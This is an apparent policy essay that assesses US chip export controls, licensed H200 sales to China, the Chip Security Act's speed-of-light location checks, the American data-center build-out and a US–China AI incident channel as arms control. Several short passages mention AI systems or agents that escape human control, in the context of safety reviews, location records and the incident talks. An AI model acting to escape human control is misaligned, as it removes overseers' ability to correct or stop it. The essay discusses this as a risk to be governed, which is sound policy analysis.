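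### Why a one-sided rule is not arms control

Denial fails the reciprocity test because the 1961 definition requires cooperation between potential enemies, and the chip controls need none from China. They do need cooperation from NVIDIA, ASML, and data center owners in Malaysia, but none of these is a potential enemy.

American companies lose sales under the chip controls, but that is a commercial loss, unlike the military restraint in Schelling's test moratorium. The United States gives up no computing power, and China can't earn any American restraint by complying, since Washington could tighten the rules even if every Chinese company obeyed them.

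Belfield's comparison with nuclear non-proliferation is a better reply, because many people count efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons as arms control. But under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. The chip controls only restrict supply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes something closer to the treaty, a Secure Chips Agreement that could loosen restrictions on China if inspectors could verify its assurances.

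Denial may still serve one of the three purposes, just as putting one's own missiles in concrete silos may. But reciprocity matters in practice, because a country has some reason to keep a restraint that it has agreed to and that also binds its rival. China has no such reason to respect the chip controls, so they last only as long as the United States and its suppliers can enforce them.

Supporters can also argue that denial gives Washington leverage, because it could offer to relax the controls in later talks. That works only if Beijing believes the controls would end, which is hard to believe when both American parties support them.

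### How denial could make war less likely

The best case for denial starts from the view that aggressive states cause wars. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that the Chinese Communist Party is planning an invasion of Taiwan, and that American policies can help deter China but the decision rests with the Party. If Chinese leaders are weighing such an attack, anything that lowers its chance of success should make them less likely to try it. Advanced AI might help them find targets, break into networks or coordinate drones, so keeping it from them could help deter a war.

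A clear gap in power might also prevent miscalculation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may go to war because each thinks it has a good chance of winning. The weaker side would be less likely to make that mistake if the other were obviously far ahead.

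Some evidence suggests that denial has kept China weaker. Harithas projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have about three times as many AI chips as China, and better ones. Tarun Chhabra, in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, argues that the race would be much tighter if China had been able to add those chips to its talent and energy. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, but Chinese companies would very likely have bought more chips.

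It is less clear that the gap limits what China can do. Harithas thought that China could already gather enough chips in one place to match the largest American training runs of the time, and that the controls would matter more once training a single model took millions of chips. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the industry research firm SemiAnalysis says its data show restricted NVIDIA chips reaching China that draw more than 1.5 gigawatts in total, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

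*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a historical review that found no substantial evidence that Western export controls had much effect on Soviet technology during the Cold War. AI chips may be a better target than most of what those controls covered, because so few companies can make them. But scarcity can push engineers to use chips more efficiently, and the paper cites a Brookings analysis suggesting that the chip controls may be speeding up Chinese progress in this way.

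All this evidence concerns chips and models, so it doesn't show that Chinese leaders have become more cautious about war, which the deterrence argument requires. The argument from gaining time is also incomplete, because a delay makes war less likely only if governments use it to reach an agreement or make their forces safer.

### How denial could make war more likely

The best case against denial starts from the fear that shifts in power create. Rendall and colleagues point out that scholars since Thucydides have seen such shifts between states as a cause of war, and they describe several ways AI could make one look dangerous. Some analysts worry that AI might locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles or make a missile shield work, leaving the enemy unable to retaliate. Others, such as the political scientist James Fearon, think countermeasures would defeat such a system. Even an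 unfounded fear of this kind could make a government quicker to fire in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues add that a weaker state that is falling further behind may be tempted to let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons.

Because denial is meant to hold China back, it could sharpen these fears in Beijing and strengthen the motive for preventive war. More effective denial makes China less able to win a war, which supports deterrence, but it also gives Beijing more reason to fear waiting.

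Taiwan is a concrete example of the problem, because TSMC makes most of the world's best AI chips there. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a Chinese invasion would damage the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's, and might even give China a decisive advantage. The chip controls created part of this imbalance. If China could buy freely from TSMC, it would have a strong reason to keep the factories running, and denying it chips weakens that reason. A war over Taiwan would harm China in many other ways, and its leaders would probably decide on other grounds, but the imbalance still works against deterrence.

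The evidence of retaliation is stronger than the evidence of fear. *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026) reports that China responded to the earlier controls by restricting exports of critical minerals and filing a complaint at the World Trade Organization. On November 17, 2026, a day after the United States released the remote access rule, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American restrictions "typical economic coercion" and promised to take necessary measures (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The same day, the commerce ministry said the rule departed from a consensus between the two heads of state, threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, and asked to return to consultation (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

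The timing may have made matters worse. President Trump was due in China that week, and American officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). Still, both ministries complained mainly about trade, supply chains and American interference in other countries' business, and neither treated the rule as a step toward war. Public statements are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders fear, but the response so far looks like an economic dispute that could damage relations more broadly.

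The controls also encourage China to build a chip industry that the United States can't influence. Liu and Lee conclude that export controls often unintentionally strengthen Chinese self-reliance and research. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, China's annual spending on domestic chipmaking matches the entire CHIPS Act, the 2022 American law that subsidizes chip factories. Chhabra replies that China would have pursued its own chips anyway, as it has in many other industries. He is probably right about the goal, but the controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips that are worse than NVIDIA's, and those purchases help fund better ones.

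A separate Chinese chip industry has mixed effects on the likelihood of war. It may calm Chinese leaders, who have a reason to wait if they expect to catch up. But it makes Chinese computing harder to monitor. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may respond to the remote access rule by training their models in China and using foreign data centers mainly to run them. Chips rented in Malaysia are overseen by owners whom Washington can question or penalize, but Huawei chips in western China are not.

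Denial gives China another reason for secrecy, because Washington may use whatever it learns to tighten the controls. Harithas expects China to conceal its weaknesses and its strengths, perhaps by hiding large clusters of chips at aluminum smelters, where heavy electricity use would attract no attention. He thinks the United States might not learn of major advances until a year or two after they happen. If this secrecy leads American officials to assume the worst, the United States may keep building even when it is far ahead, as in Schelling's missile race. Denial is therefore probably bad for arms-race stability, although its overall effect on the likelihood of war is uncertain.

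### Damage and cost

If war came anyway, denial might limit the damage a little. China might have fewer or less capable autonomous weapons and weaker tools for attacking computer networks. But both countries' nuclear arsenals would be as destructive as before, and the controls place no limit on what the United States could use. They also do not help the two governments communicate during a war or end one.

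On the extended reading, denial might reduce the number of laboratories able to build an AI system that escapes human control, and it might give American companies enough of a lead to work more carefully. Rendall and colleagues fear that a race for the lead will instead weaken safety practices and regulation. They argue that China does not yet seem set on a race to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking one. A lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it to work more carefully, and the controls don't require American companies to do so.

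Denial does worst at reducing costs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a Reuters report that new restrictions in 2025 would cost NVIDIA $8 billion in sales in one quarter. Customers delayed or canceled $12.58 billion in AI cloud business within weeks of the remote access rule, according to SemiAnalysis, though some of that business may return once data centers have licenses. A CSIS study of thirty firms found no harm to innovation, so the lost sales don't seem to have held back American research so far. China pays for factories that duplicate those in Taiwan, though it would probably have paid for some of them without the controls.

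The controls would make preparing for war cheaper only if at least one side felt able to spend less. China is spending more to escape them, and according to Harithas, the United States combines them with heavy investment at home. The controls also do considerable political harm. The AI Diffusion rule angered allies, and the 2026 rule threatens penalties against countries whose only part in the rivalry is that they have data centers.

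## Licensed chip sales to China and checks on where chips go

Some advanced chips can still be sold to China legally. Since January 2026, the US government has considered licenses for chips about as good as NVIDIA's H200. Congress is also close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would make sellers check that nobody has smuggled their chips to China. The licensing rule sets a ratio between Chinese and American purchases, much as naval treaties once set ratios between countries' battleship fleets, and the act would create a kind of inspection system. Ratios and inspections are standard arms control tools, so both measures might do better on the four questions than the policy of denial they grew out of.

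### The rule of January 15, 2026

Before the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial, which meant that it normally refused. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for some chips. The bureau can still refuse any application, and it considers one under the new policy only if the exporter certifies several things:

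- The chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and exchanges less than 6,500 gigabytes per second with its memory. It was also on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify.
- China and Macau together will receive no more than half as much of the product as customers have received for use in the United States.
- The sale will not delay American orders for advanced chips, or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
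- The buyer screens its own customers, so that armed forces, weapons programs and blacklisted companies cannot use the chips over a network. The exporter must also list the intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.
- An independent American laboratory will check every shipment before it leaves the United States, by testing a sample, to confirm that the chips are no better than the application describes.

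A buyer that rents out the chips also needs the bureau's agreement to give the weights of models trained on them to anyone not named in the license.

The rule eases restrictions only on direct exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Shipments from other countries still face a presumption of denial, so an H200 that TSMC makes in Taiwan has to pass through the United States to reach Shanghai. The United States has put a 25 percent tariff on these chips, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). A Chinese company that wants the same chip for a data center in Malaysia also faces a presumption of denial, so the rule is stricter for its data centers there than for those in China.

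The bureau said it wanted to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding "the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". Its aim was advantage, which it pursued by controlling sales instead of refusing them.

### How the 50 percent cap works

The cap applies to each product separately. The bureau compares the total processing performance of the chips shipped to China and Macau with that of the chips shipped to American users between the product's commercial launch in the United States and the date of the application. Because the chips are identical, this gives the same result as counting them.

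If, for example, American users have received 400,000 units of a chip, at most 200,000 may go to China. If American purchases double to 800,000, the cap doubles to 400,000. China can then buy more chips, but the American lead in that product also grows, from 200,000 chips to 400,000.

The cap does not take into account newer products sold only in the United States. Suppose that, in the original example, American companies also install 600,000 of a newer chip that is four times as powerful. These are equivalent to 2.4 million older chips, which brings the American total to the equivalent of 2.8 million. China has 200,000, or about 7 percent as much. A cap of one half on a single product can therefore leave a far larger gap overall. Once American buyers stop ordering the older chip, the cap on it stops rising.

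The cap also discourages chips designed for China alone. It limits a chip's sales to China to half the amount sold to American customers, so a chip with no American customers could not be sold there.

These rules don't limit either country's total computing power. American companies can buy as many chips as they like, and the supply condition puts their orders first. The cap on sales to China leaves out Huawei's chips and smuggled ones. Licensed chips add to whatever China can get elsewhere, so China can build faster than it could under a complete ban. The cap does preserve an American lead in American chips.

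The Washington Naval Treaty limited Japan to a smaller fleet than the United States but also capped the American fleet. By contrast, China has not agreed to the chip ratio, which limits sales to China to half of American shipments, and the United States has offered no limit in return. The United States can also change the ratio at any time. Exporters report their American shipments to the Bureau of Industry and Security, so China cannot check how many chips the ratio allows.

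A cap of one half is also poor for stability. If each country felt secure only while the other had less than twice as much as it did, as in Schelling's missile example, the cap would hold China exactly at the point where it wants to build more, even without counting the newer chips.

### What China has received

By July 2026, more Chinese companies had licenses for Nvidia's H200 chips, but almost no chips had arrived, according to the trade press report *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). Part of the obstacle was that Beijing approves imports case by case. In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle.

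The licenses allowed far more than that. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, counted about ten approved buyers with up to 75,000 chips each, and reported in September that Chinese customs was still blocking the chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported a limit of 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that those chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which cannot supply enough power to run them.

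Even so, NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that would be about 80,000 chips, or roughly a tenth of what Stan's figures would allow.

On November 17, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping US-approved AI chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to the Reuters story in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The board has since reinstated Jensen Huang, the chief executive she temporarily replaced, according to VoteWiser's *Jensen Huang faces Senate hearing as both parties attack his return*, so the decision may change.

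*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on December 4 that Washington still allowed H200 sales case by case. The proposed ban would cover NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months.

For a while, Washington and Beijing both limited sales of the same chips. Neither did so because the other did, although the result looks a little like mutual restraint. Washington wanted to protect its lead, and Beijing apparently wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. If Washington had dropped its cap, Beijing would still have had the same reason to keep the chips out.

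### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee later approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). In June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* by Michigan congressman Huizenga (2026) proposed adding a version of the act to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

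On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed. The Chip Security Act is probably one of the three, since Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) listed it among three candidates in November. The act is therefore likely to become law soon, though its final wording may differ from Huizenga's.

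Under Huizenga's version, the Commerce Department would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data center chips that companies send abroad or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted a chip to a country under a US arms embargo, or to any other country the department names. The department could choose among several methods and vary them by region:

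- auditors visit the data center and count the chips;
- an American company, or another that the department trusts, attests that it has kept control of them;
- the chips exchange signals with a server at a known location;
- the seller uses some other method that gives similar confidence.

The signal method uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. If the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no farther away than *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers per second. A chip in Kuala Lumpur can answer a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers from Singapore, needs at least 30 milliseconds. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem closer only by stealing the key and using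 it on a machine near the server.

An unplugged chip does not reply, so a missing reply has to lead to an inspection or a report. Huizenga's version allows the department to require such reports. The signals also show where a chip is but not who is using it, so they would not reveal that a Chinese company was renting a chip in Malaysia.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents NVIDIA and other chip companies, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and cosponsor of the act, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. NVIDIA has not confirmed this, but in December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centers and could indicate which country each chip is in. Basic location checks are therefore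 probably feasible, although a tool for cooperative customers may not stop a determined smuggler.

Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require surprise ones. An operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips in or out of a data center beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, and it would matter even more if the inspectors represented a rival government.

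The Commerce Department would be the main user of the information. Huizenga's version allows the department to record each exported chip's location and current user, and to require companies to supply the details. The version does not provide for showing the record to another government.

### Using location checks to reassure a rival

Rehman argues that Congress should make the record mandatory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty. Even without a treaty, it might calm the competition a little, because a better count of smuggled chips would help American officials avoid the kind of overestimate that drove Schelling's missile race. But the record would not improve Chinese officials' estimates of the United States.

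To reassure Beijing as well, the system would have to cover chips in the United States. Huizenga's version does not direct the Commerce Department to apply it there, which leaves out the chips Chinese officials would most want to count. Washington would want Huawei's chips included, because the count would otherwise become less useful as Chinese companies switched to domestic chips.

The two governments would also need a list of chips to check against. An exporter knows how many chips it has sold, so it notices when one stops responding to location checks. China has no such list for chips delivered inside the United States, and location checks cannot reveal undeclared chips. Inspectors would have to count chips as they left the factories. This may be manageable at TSMC, but harder at Chinese factories that supply only Chinese customers.

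Sharing the data raises the problem Schelling saw with missiles, since a precise map of an enemy's data centers could also be used to target them. The governments could share national totals and allow inspectors to check a few sites, which would reveal less but make cheating easier. Neither side would readily trust software that the other had written, so engineers from both countries would need to examine the mechanism. Each country might also run its own servers near the other's data centers. With a server in Virginia, for example, China could measure how long replies took without having to trust its American hosts.

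Foster plans a stricter bill that could undo these benefits. It would require a license to operate an advanced chip, and the license would have to be verified before the chip could connect. The issuer might then be able to shut down chips by refusing to renew their licenses. If the requirement applied to American chips in China, it would create the same first-strike danger as an off switch that a rival can reach. Huizenga's version does not direct the department to require an off switch. Its supporters may mainly want to protect sales, but the omission is also better for crisis stability.

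### The two measures on the four questions

Neither measure is reciprocal. The licensing rule comes closer because, according to Reuters, Washington and Beijing negotiated the arrangement. But an agreement to trade is different from an agreement to limit forces, and the United States gave up no computing power. Stan reports that the US trade representative said the two sides did not discuss chip controls when their presidents met in May 2026. The Chip Security Act would enforce American rules abroad and place no new restraint on the United States.

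Licensed sales could still weaken China's motive for preventive war and give it more reason to keep TSMC's factories running, but only if Beijing expects the sales to continue. In four years, Washington has banned the sale of such chips to China, tightened the ban and then partly lifted it. NVIDIA stopped shipping within months of the first deliveries. Chatham House says American policy is too inconsistent for allies to plan around, and Chinese leaders have even less reason to rely on it.

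People who think aggressive states cause wars will see the sales as a mistake, since better chips could help China's armed forces. The rule excludes military users, but the exporter must rely largely on what the buyer reports about its own customers. At the volumes sold so far, both the calming effect and the military benefit are probably small.

The Chip Security Act would make it harder to evade the denial of chips to China, strengthening both the deterrent effect of denial and the fears it may create in Beijing. The Act would also give the United States better information about smuggling, a modest gain for arms-race stability. Neither the Act nor licensed sales would probably limit the damage if war came anyway, since neither restricts weapons or helps the two governments communicate.

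The licensing rule could save money if Chinese companies bought American chips instead of paying for substitutes, but Beijing's import limits suggest that it would pay for many of the substitutes anyway. Location checks would cost sellers and data centers some money, but they might reduce the political damage from denying chips. According to the findings in the Senate version, published by the US Congress, detecting smuggling would allow more flexible controls and larger shipments to partner countries. That would ease disputes like the one over the AI Diffusion rule, as long as those countries accept an American record of the chips in their data centers.

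On the extended reading, a location record could help officials find the chips running an AI system that had escaped human control, but the owner would still have to shut the system down. Licensed sales might enable more companies to build such a system, and the rule sets no safety conditions on the models they train.

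## The American build-out of computing capacity

While the United States limits the chips that China can get, it is building computing capacity at home as fast as it can and selling more to friendly countries. None of this is arms control in the 1961 sense, because it involves no cooperation with China. But it affects the purpose of arms control that debates about compute most often leave out, which is lowering the cost of being prepared for war. How much the build-out works against that purpose depends on how much of it is preparation for war.

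### Measures that promote computing

The Trump administration set out its policy in *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, July 2025). The White House summary describes "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and says that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. The plan calls for faster permits, a larger grid, more American chip factories, secure data centers for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and exports of American AI to allies. The plan has no legal force, so the government's later actions matter more.

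That same month, President Trump signed the executive order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, as well as the power plants, transmission lines and chip factories that supply them. The Commerce Department can offer qualifying projects loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy their output. Federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost will normally not trigger an environmental review. The order also opened federal land to data centers, including parts of military bases. In September 2026 the Interior Department told its officials to identify public land for data centers, according to *The AI Boom Comes for America's Public Lands* (2026), in the newsletter Our Public Lands & Waters.

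Congress has now gone further with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on December 3, 2026 (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) reports that the act sets tighter deadlines for environmental reviews and gives developers more protection against lawsuits. That should speed up the transmission lines that data centers need. But the act may have only a modest effect on the data centers themselves, because most stand on private land, where state and local authorities decide what a company can build.

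The government also funds chipmaking. In July 2026 it signed letters of intent to give seven semiconductor companies $874 million in return for minority stakes, according to *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies* (Nazzaro, 2026). A year earlier it had announced a 10 percent stake in Intel in return for roughly $11 billion in subsidies. In October 2026 it offered four more companies up to $389 million for research, according to *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 4 Companies* (NIST, 2026).

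The American AI Exports Program helps groups of companies sell complete packages of chips, models, security and applications abroad. The government now calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, and has renamed the program to match. In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose the first 33 groups, which get diplomatic help, faster export reviews and priority for federal financing, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). The law firm Simpson Thacher notes in *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) that the program excludes Chinese companies and technologies.

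The department also makes separate deals with governments. On November 23 it agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). As many as 200,000 of them would go to data centers that American companies run there.

### Growth and spending

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Its page *AI chips* also shows capacity to run AI agents growing faster, by 4.6 times in a year. In January 2026, Epoch estimated that the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million NVIDIA H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents,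 Epoch AI finds*, 2026).

Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's AI data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Good figures for total Chinese spending are much harder to find than figures for capacity.

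In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) puts total capital expenditure on the AI race at up to $9 trillion over five years, or as much as $1.8 trillion a year. He lists this sum among the constraints on the race because capital markets may not be able to finance it. Federal awards to chip companies come to about $12 billion, less than one percent of a single year's spending at that rate. Almost all the money is therefore private, so the build-out's cost as preparation for war depends mainly on how one counts private spending.

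### Spending that cancels out

Schelling thought the superpowers could save money if both gave up programs that cancel each other out. Spending cancels out when it is valuable only relative to what the rival has. If two countries each buy 100 missiles to keep up with each other, both are poorer and neither gains an advantage. A computer that helps a company in Boston find a new drug is different, because the drug still works if a company in Shanghai finds another.

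Computing for military use fits this standard most clearly. Much of one country's spending on AI for breaking into networks goes to overcoming the other's spending on AI for defending them. The secure military data centers in the Action Plan also fit the standard.

An American chip factory that duplicates one in Taiwan is partly insurance against a war, so the extra cost of building it at home is a cost of being prepared. But the factory does more than cancel out a Chinese one. If the United States depended less on Taiwan, an invasion would do less damage to American AI, and China would gain less by invading.

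Most AI spending goes on neither of these, but some American and Chinese spending may still cancel out because of its speed. Ferguson suggests that the computing power a dollar buys may double every 12 to 16 months. If so, chips that cost $10 billion today would cost between $5 billion and $6 billion a year from now. A company that buys today pays a premium of $4 billion to $5 billion to have them a year earlier. That may be good business if a year's use of the chips earns more than the premium. If the company would rather wait but buys now to keep China from getting ahead, the premium is a cost of the rivalry. If China hurries for the same reason, both pay the premium and neither gains on the other. A matched limit on growth could let both wait.

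### The commercial objection

One could object that nearly all of this computing is a business investment. Companies buy chips to serve customers and expect to earn the money back, while a deployed missile earns nothing. On this view, a data center is no more a cost of preparing for war than a steel mill is.

The history of chip sales supports the objection. Epoch AI estimates that capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that growth has since slowed. The surge followed successful products rather than any move by Beijing, and it came two years before the Action Plan. Growth hasn't visibly sped up since the plan, although some of the government's measures may not have had time to work, because power lines and factories take years to build. Epoch also finds that demand for chips still exceeds supply.

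Some of the government's help may go to projects that would have happened anyway. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn against using the program merely to approve deals that industry would pursue without it. If they are right, the program adds less to the race than its supporters and critics think.

Ferguson describes two races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. Even if China had no AI industry, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still race one another, and some of their spending would only offset their rivals' spending, as happens with competing advertising campaigns. An agreement with China would not necessarily reduce this waste, because it comes from commercial competition. But Ferguson thinks the two races are connected, and he proposes a détente with China partly because it would ease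 the pressure on American companies.

### The race as a reason for speed

The best reply to the commercial objection is that the American government itself justifies the speed of the build-out by citing the race with China. In the Action Plan, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. In the plan's announcement (White House, 2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable". David Fogel, a Commerce Department official, said of AI exports that "this is a race America has to win", according to the news agency IANS in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026).

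These statements are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of them mix security with prosperity. Rubio wanted American dominance to "promote prosperity" as well as protect the country. Trump presented the December permitting law as a way to compete with China, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Trump signs energy permits bill* (2026), but the law's name refers to affordability and jobs. A government can also want to win a commercial race without expecting a war, and officials have an obvious reason to invoke China when they want Congress or the public to accept an unpopular policy.

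Under the 2025 executive order, a data center qualifies for federal help if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power or if its sponsor commits at least $500 million. Protecting national security is a separate way to qualify, so a large data center used to recommend videos could get the same help as one used to design weapons. The order does not mention China.

What the government has given up for speed provides better evidence. In May 2026 Trump postponed an order that would have set up voluntary federal reviews of advanced models before their release. According to Ferguson, Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that. He signed a weaker version in June. The rivalry apparently changed a decision, though one about safety reviews and not the number of data centers. On the extended reading, this kind of haste may be a larger cost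 than the money, because reviews might catch a dangerous model before its release.

The reply therefore only partly succeeds. Military data centers, some of the subsidies for chip factories, and whatever extra companies pay to build faster because of China are costs of being prepared. The rest of the build-out is ordinary investment. Nobody has measured how much extra companies pay for speed, and it may be a small share of the total, but even a twentieth of Ferguson's $9 trillion would be $450 billion.

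### Political costs at home

The 1961 formulation also includes political costs. Ferguson writes that one constraint on the race is a growing public backlash against its consequences, including data centers that use large amounts of resources. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 projects in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it blocked or delayed at least 106, with about $198 billion in planned investment, according to Liu and colleagues. Many opponents worry about pollution, noise and water, and would probably object just as much if China were not involved.

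Trump made the connection to China explicit in September 2026, when he wrote that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centers. Our Public Lands & Waters quotes the post alongside a poll in which 51 percent of Americans said new data centers were bad for the country and 20 percent said they were good. The rivalry does political harm when a president treats a local dispute over a power plant as help for a foreign rival, even if the rivalry didn't cause the dispute.

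### Effects on arms-race stability

The commercial objection lowers the estimate of what the build-out costs, but it does less to show that the build-out is harmless. A Chinese planner has to consider what American data centers could do in a war, whatever their owners built them for. Chips that run commercial services this year could run military ones next year, so Beijing may count most of the American total as potential military strength.

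Aiming for dominance makes the problem worse. In Schelling's missile example, both countries could stop because each felt secure even when it was somewhat behind. Suppose instead that the first country feels secure only while the second has less than *a* times the first's capacity, and the second feels secure only while the first has less than *b* times the second's. Even if both can count perfectly, they can both stop only if *a* multiplied by *b* is greater than 1. If the United States insists on having more than five times as much computing capacity as China, *a* is one-fifth, so China would have to be content with less than a fifth of the American total. By Epoch's estimates, the American lead is already about seven to one, but neither the Action Plan's summary nor the executive order specifies a level that would be enough.

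China might accept being behind for a while. In his paper for CSIS, Harithas compares the situation to nuclear deterrence, in which a country doesn't need as many weapons as its rival. But as American companies train larger models, China needs more chips to match the best of them, so even a modest Chinese goal requires more building.

Uncertainty about China's computing capacity adds some pressure on the American side as well. China's government planned a national network to pool more than 300 exaflops of computing power by 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second). Harithas estimated that the leading American laboratories had about 30 times that much at the end of 2024, but suspected that the Chinese target might be a feint. If American officials can't trust such figures, they may assume that China has much more. Outside estimates of large sites, like Epoch's for Horinger,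 can limit that error as long as China doesn't hide its biggest data centers.

For now, the build-out is only partly an arms race. American companies would keep building even without competition from China, and a shortage of good chips probably limits Chinese building more than any judgment about how much capacity is enough. The pressure to respond will grow as Chinese chip factories improve, because Beijing will then be able to match American expansion with its own. The build-out is moderately bad for arms-race stability today and likely to become worse, mainly because Washington has defined success as a lead with no upper limit.

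## The US–China dialogue and incident channel on superintelligence

Washington is pursuing a lead with no upper limit, but it is also discussing the dangers of AI with Beijing. In 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. According to Washington, they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Unlike the chip controls and the build-out, these measures work only if China cooperates.

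### What the two governments agreed

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on November 19. After the first meeting, their governments agreed to new talks on AI safety but announced few details, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that each government alert the other to serious AI incidents. Bessent said the talks covered AI agents that slip out of control and people outside government who might use AI for cyber or biological attacks (Brown, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, 2026). The talks left out chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

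When Xi's visit to Washington ended later that week, the governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for incidents. They also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Their accounts of the September and November meetings differ:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
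| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control, September | No matching statement reported | AI must stay under human control |
| Human control, November | Humans involved in military decisions | AI must stay under human control; armed forces not mentioned |

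*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the September wording, which is otherwise almost identical. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text kept "AI". The difference is harmless if Washington means AI by the term, but it could matter if officials later disagree about whether an ordinary model is advanced enough for the channel to cover.

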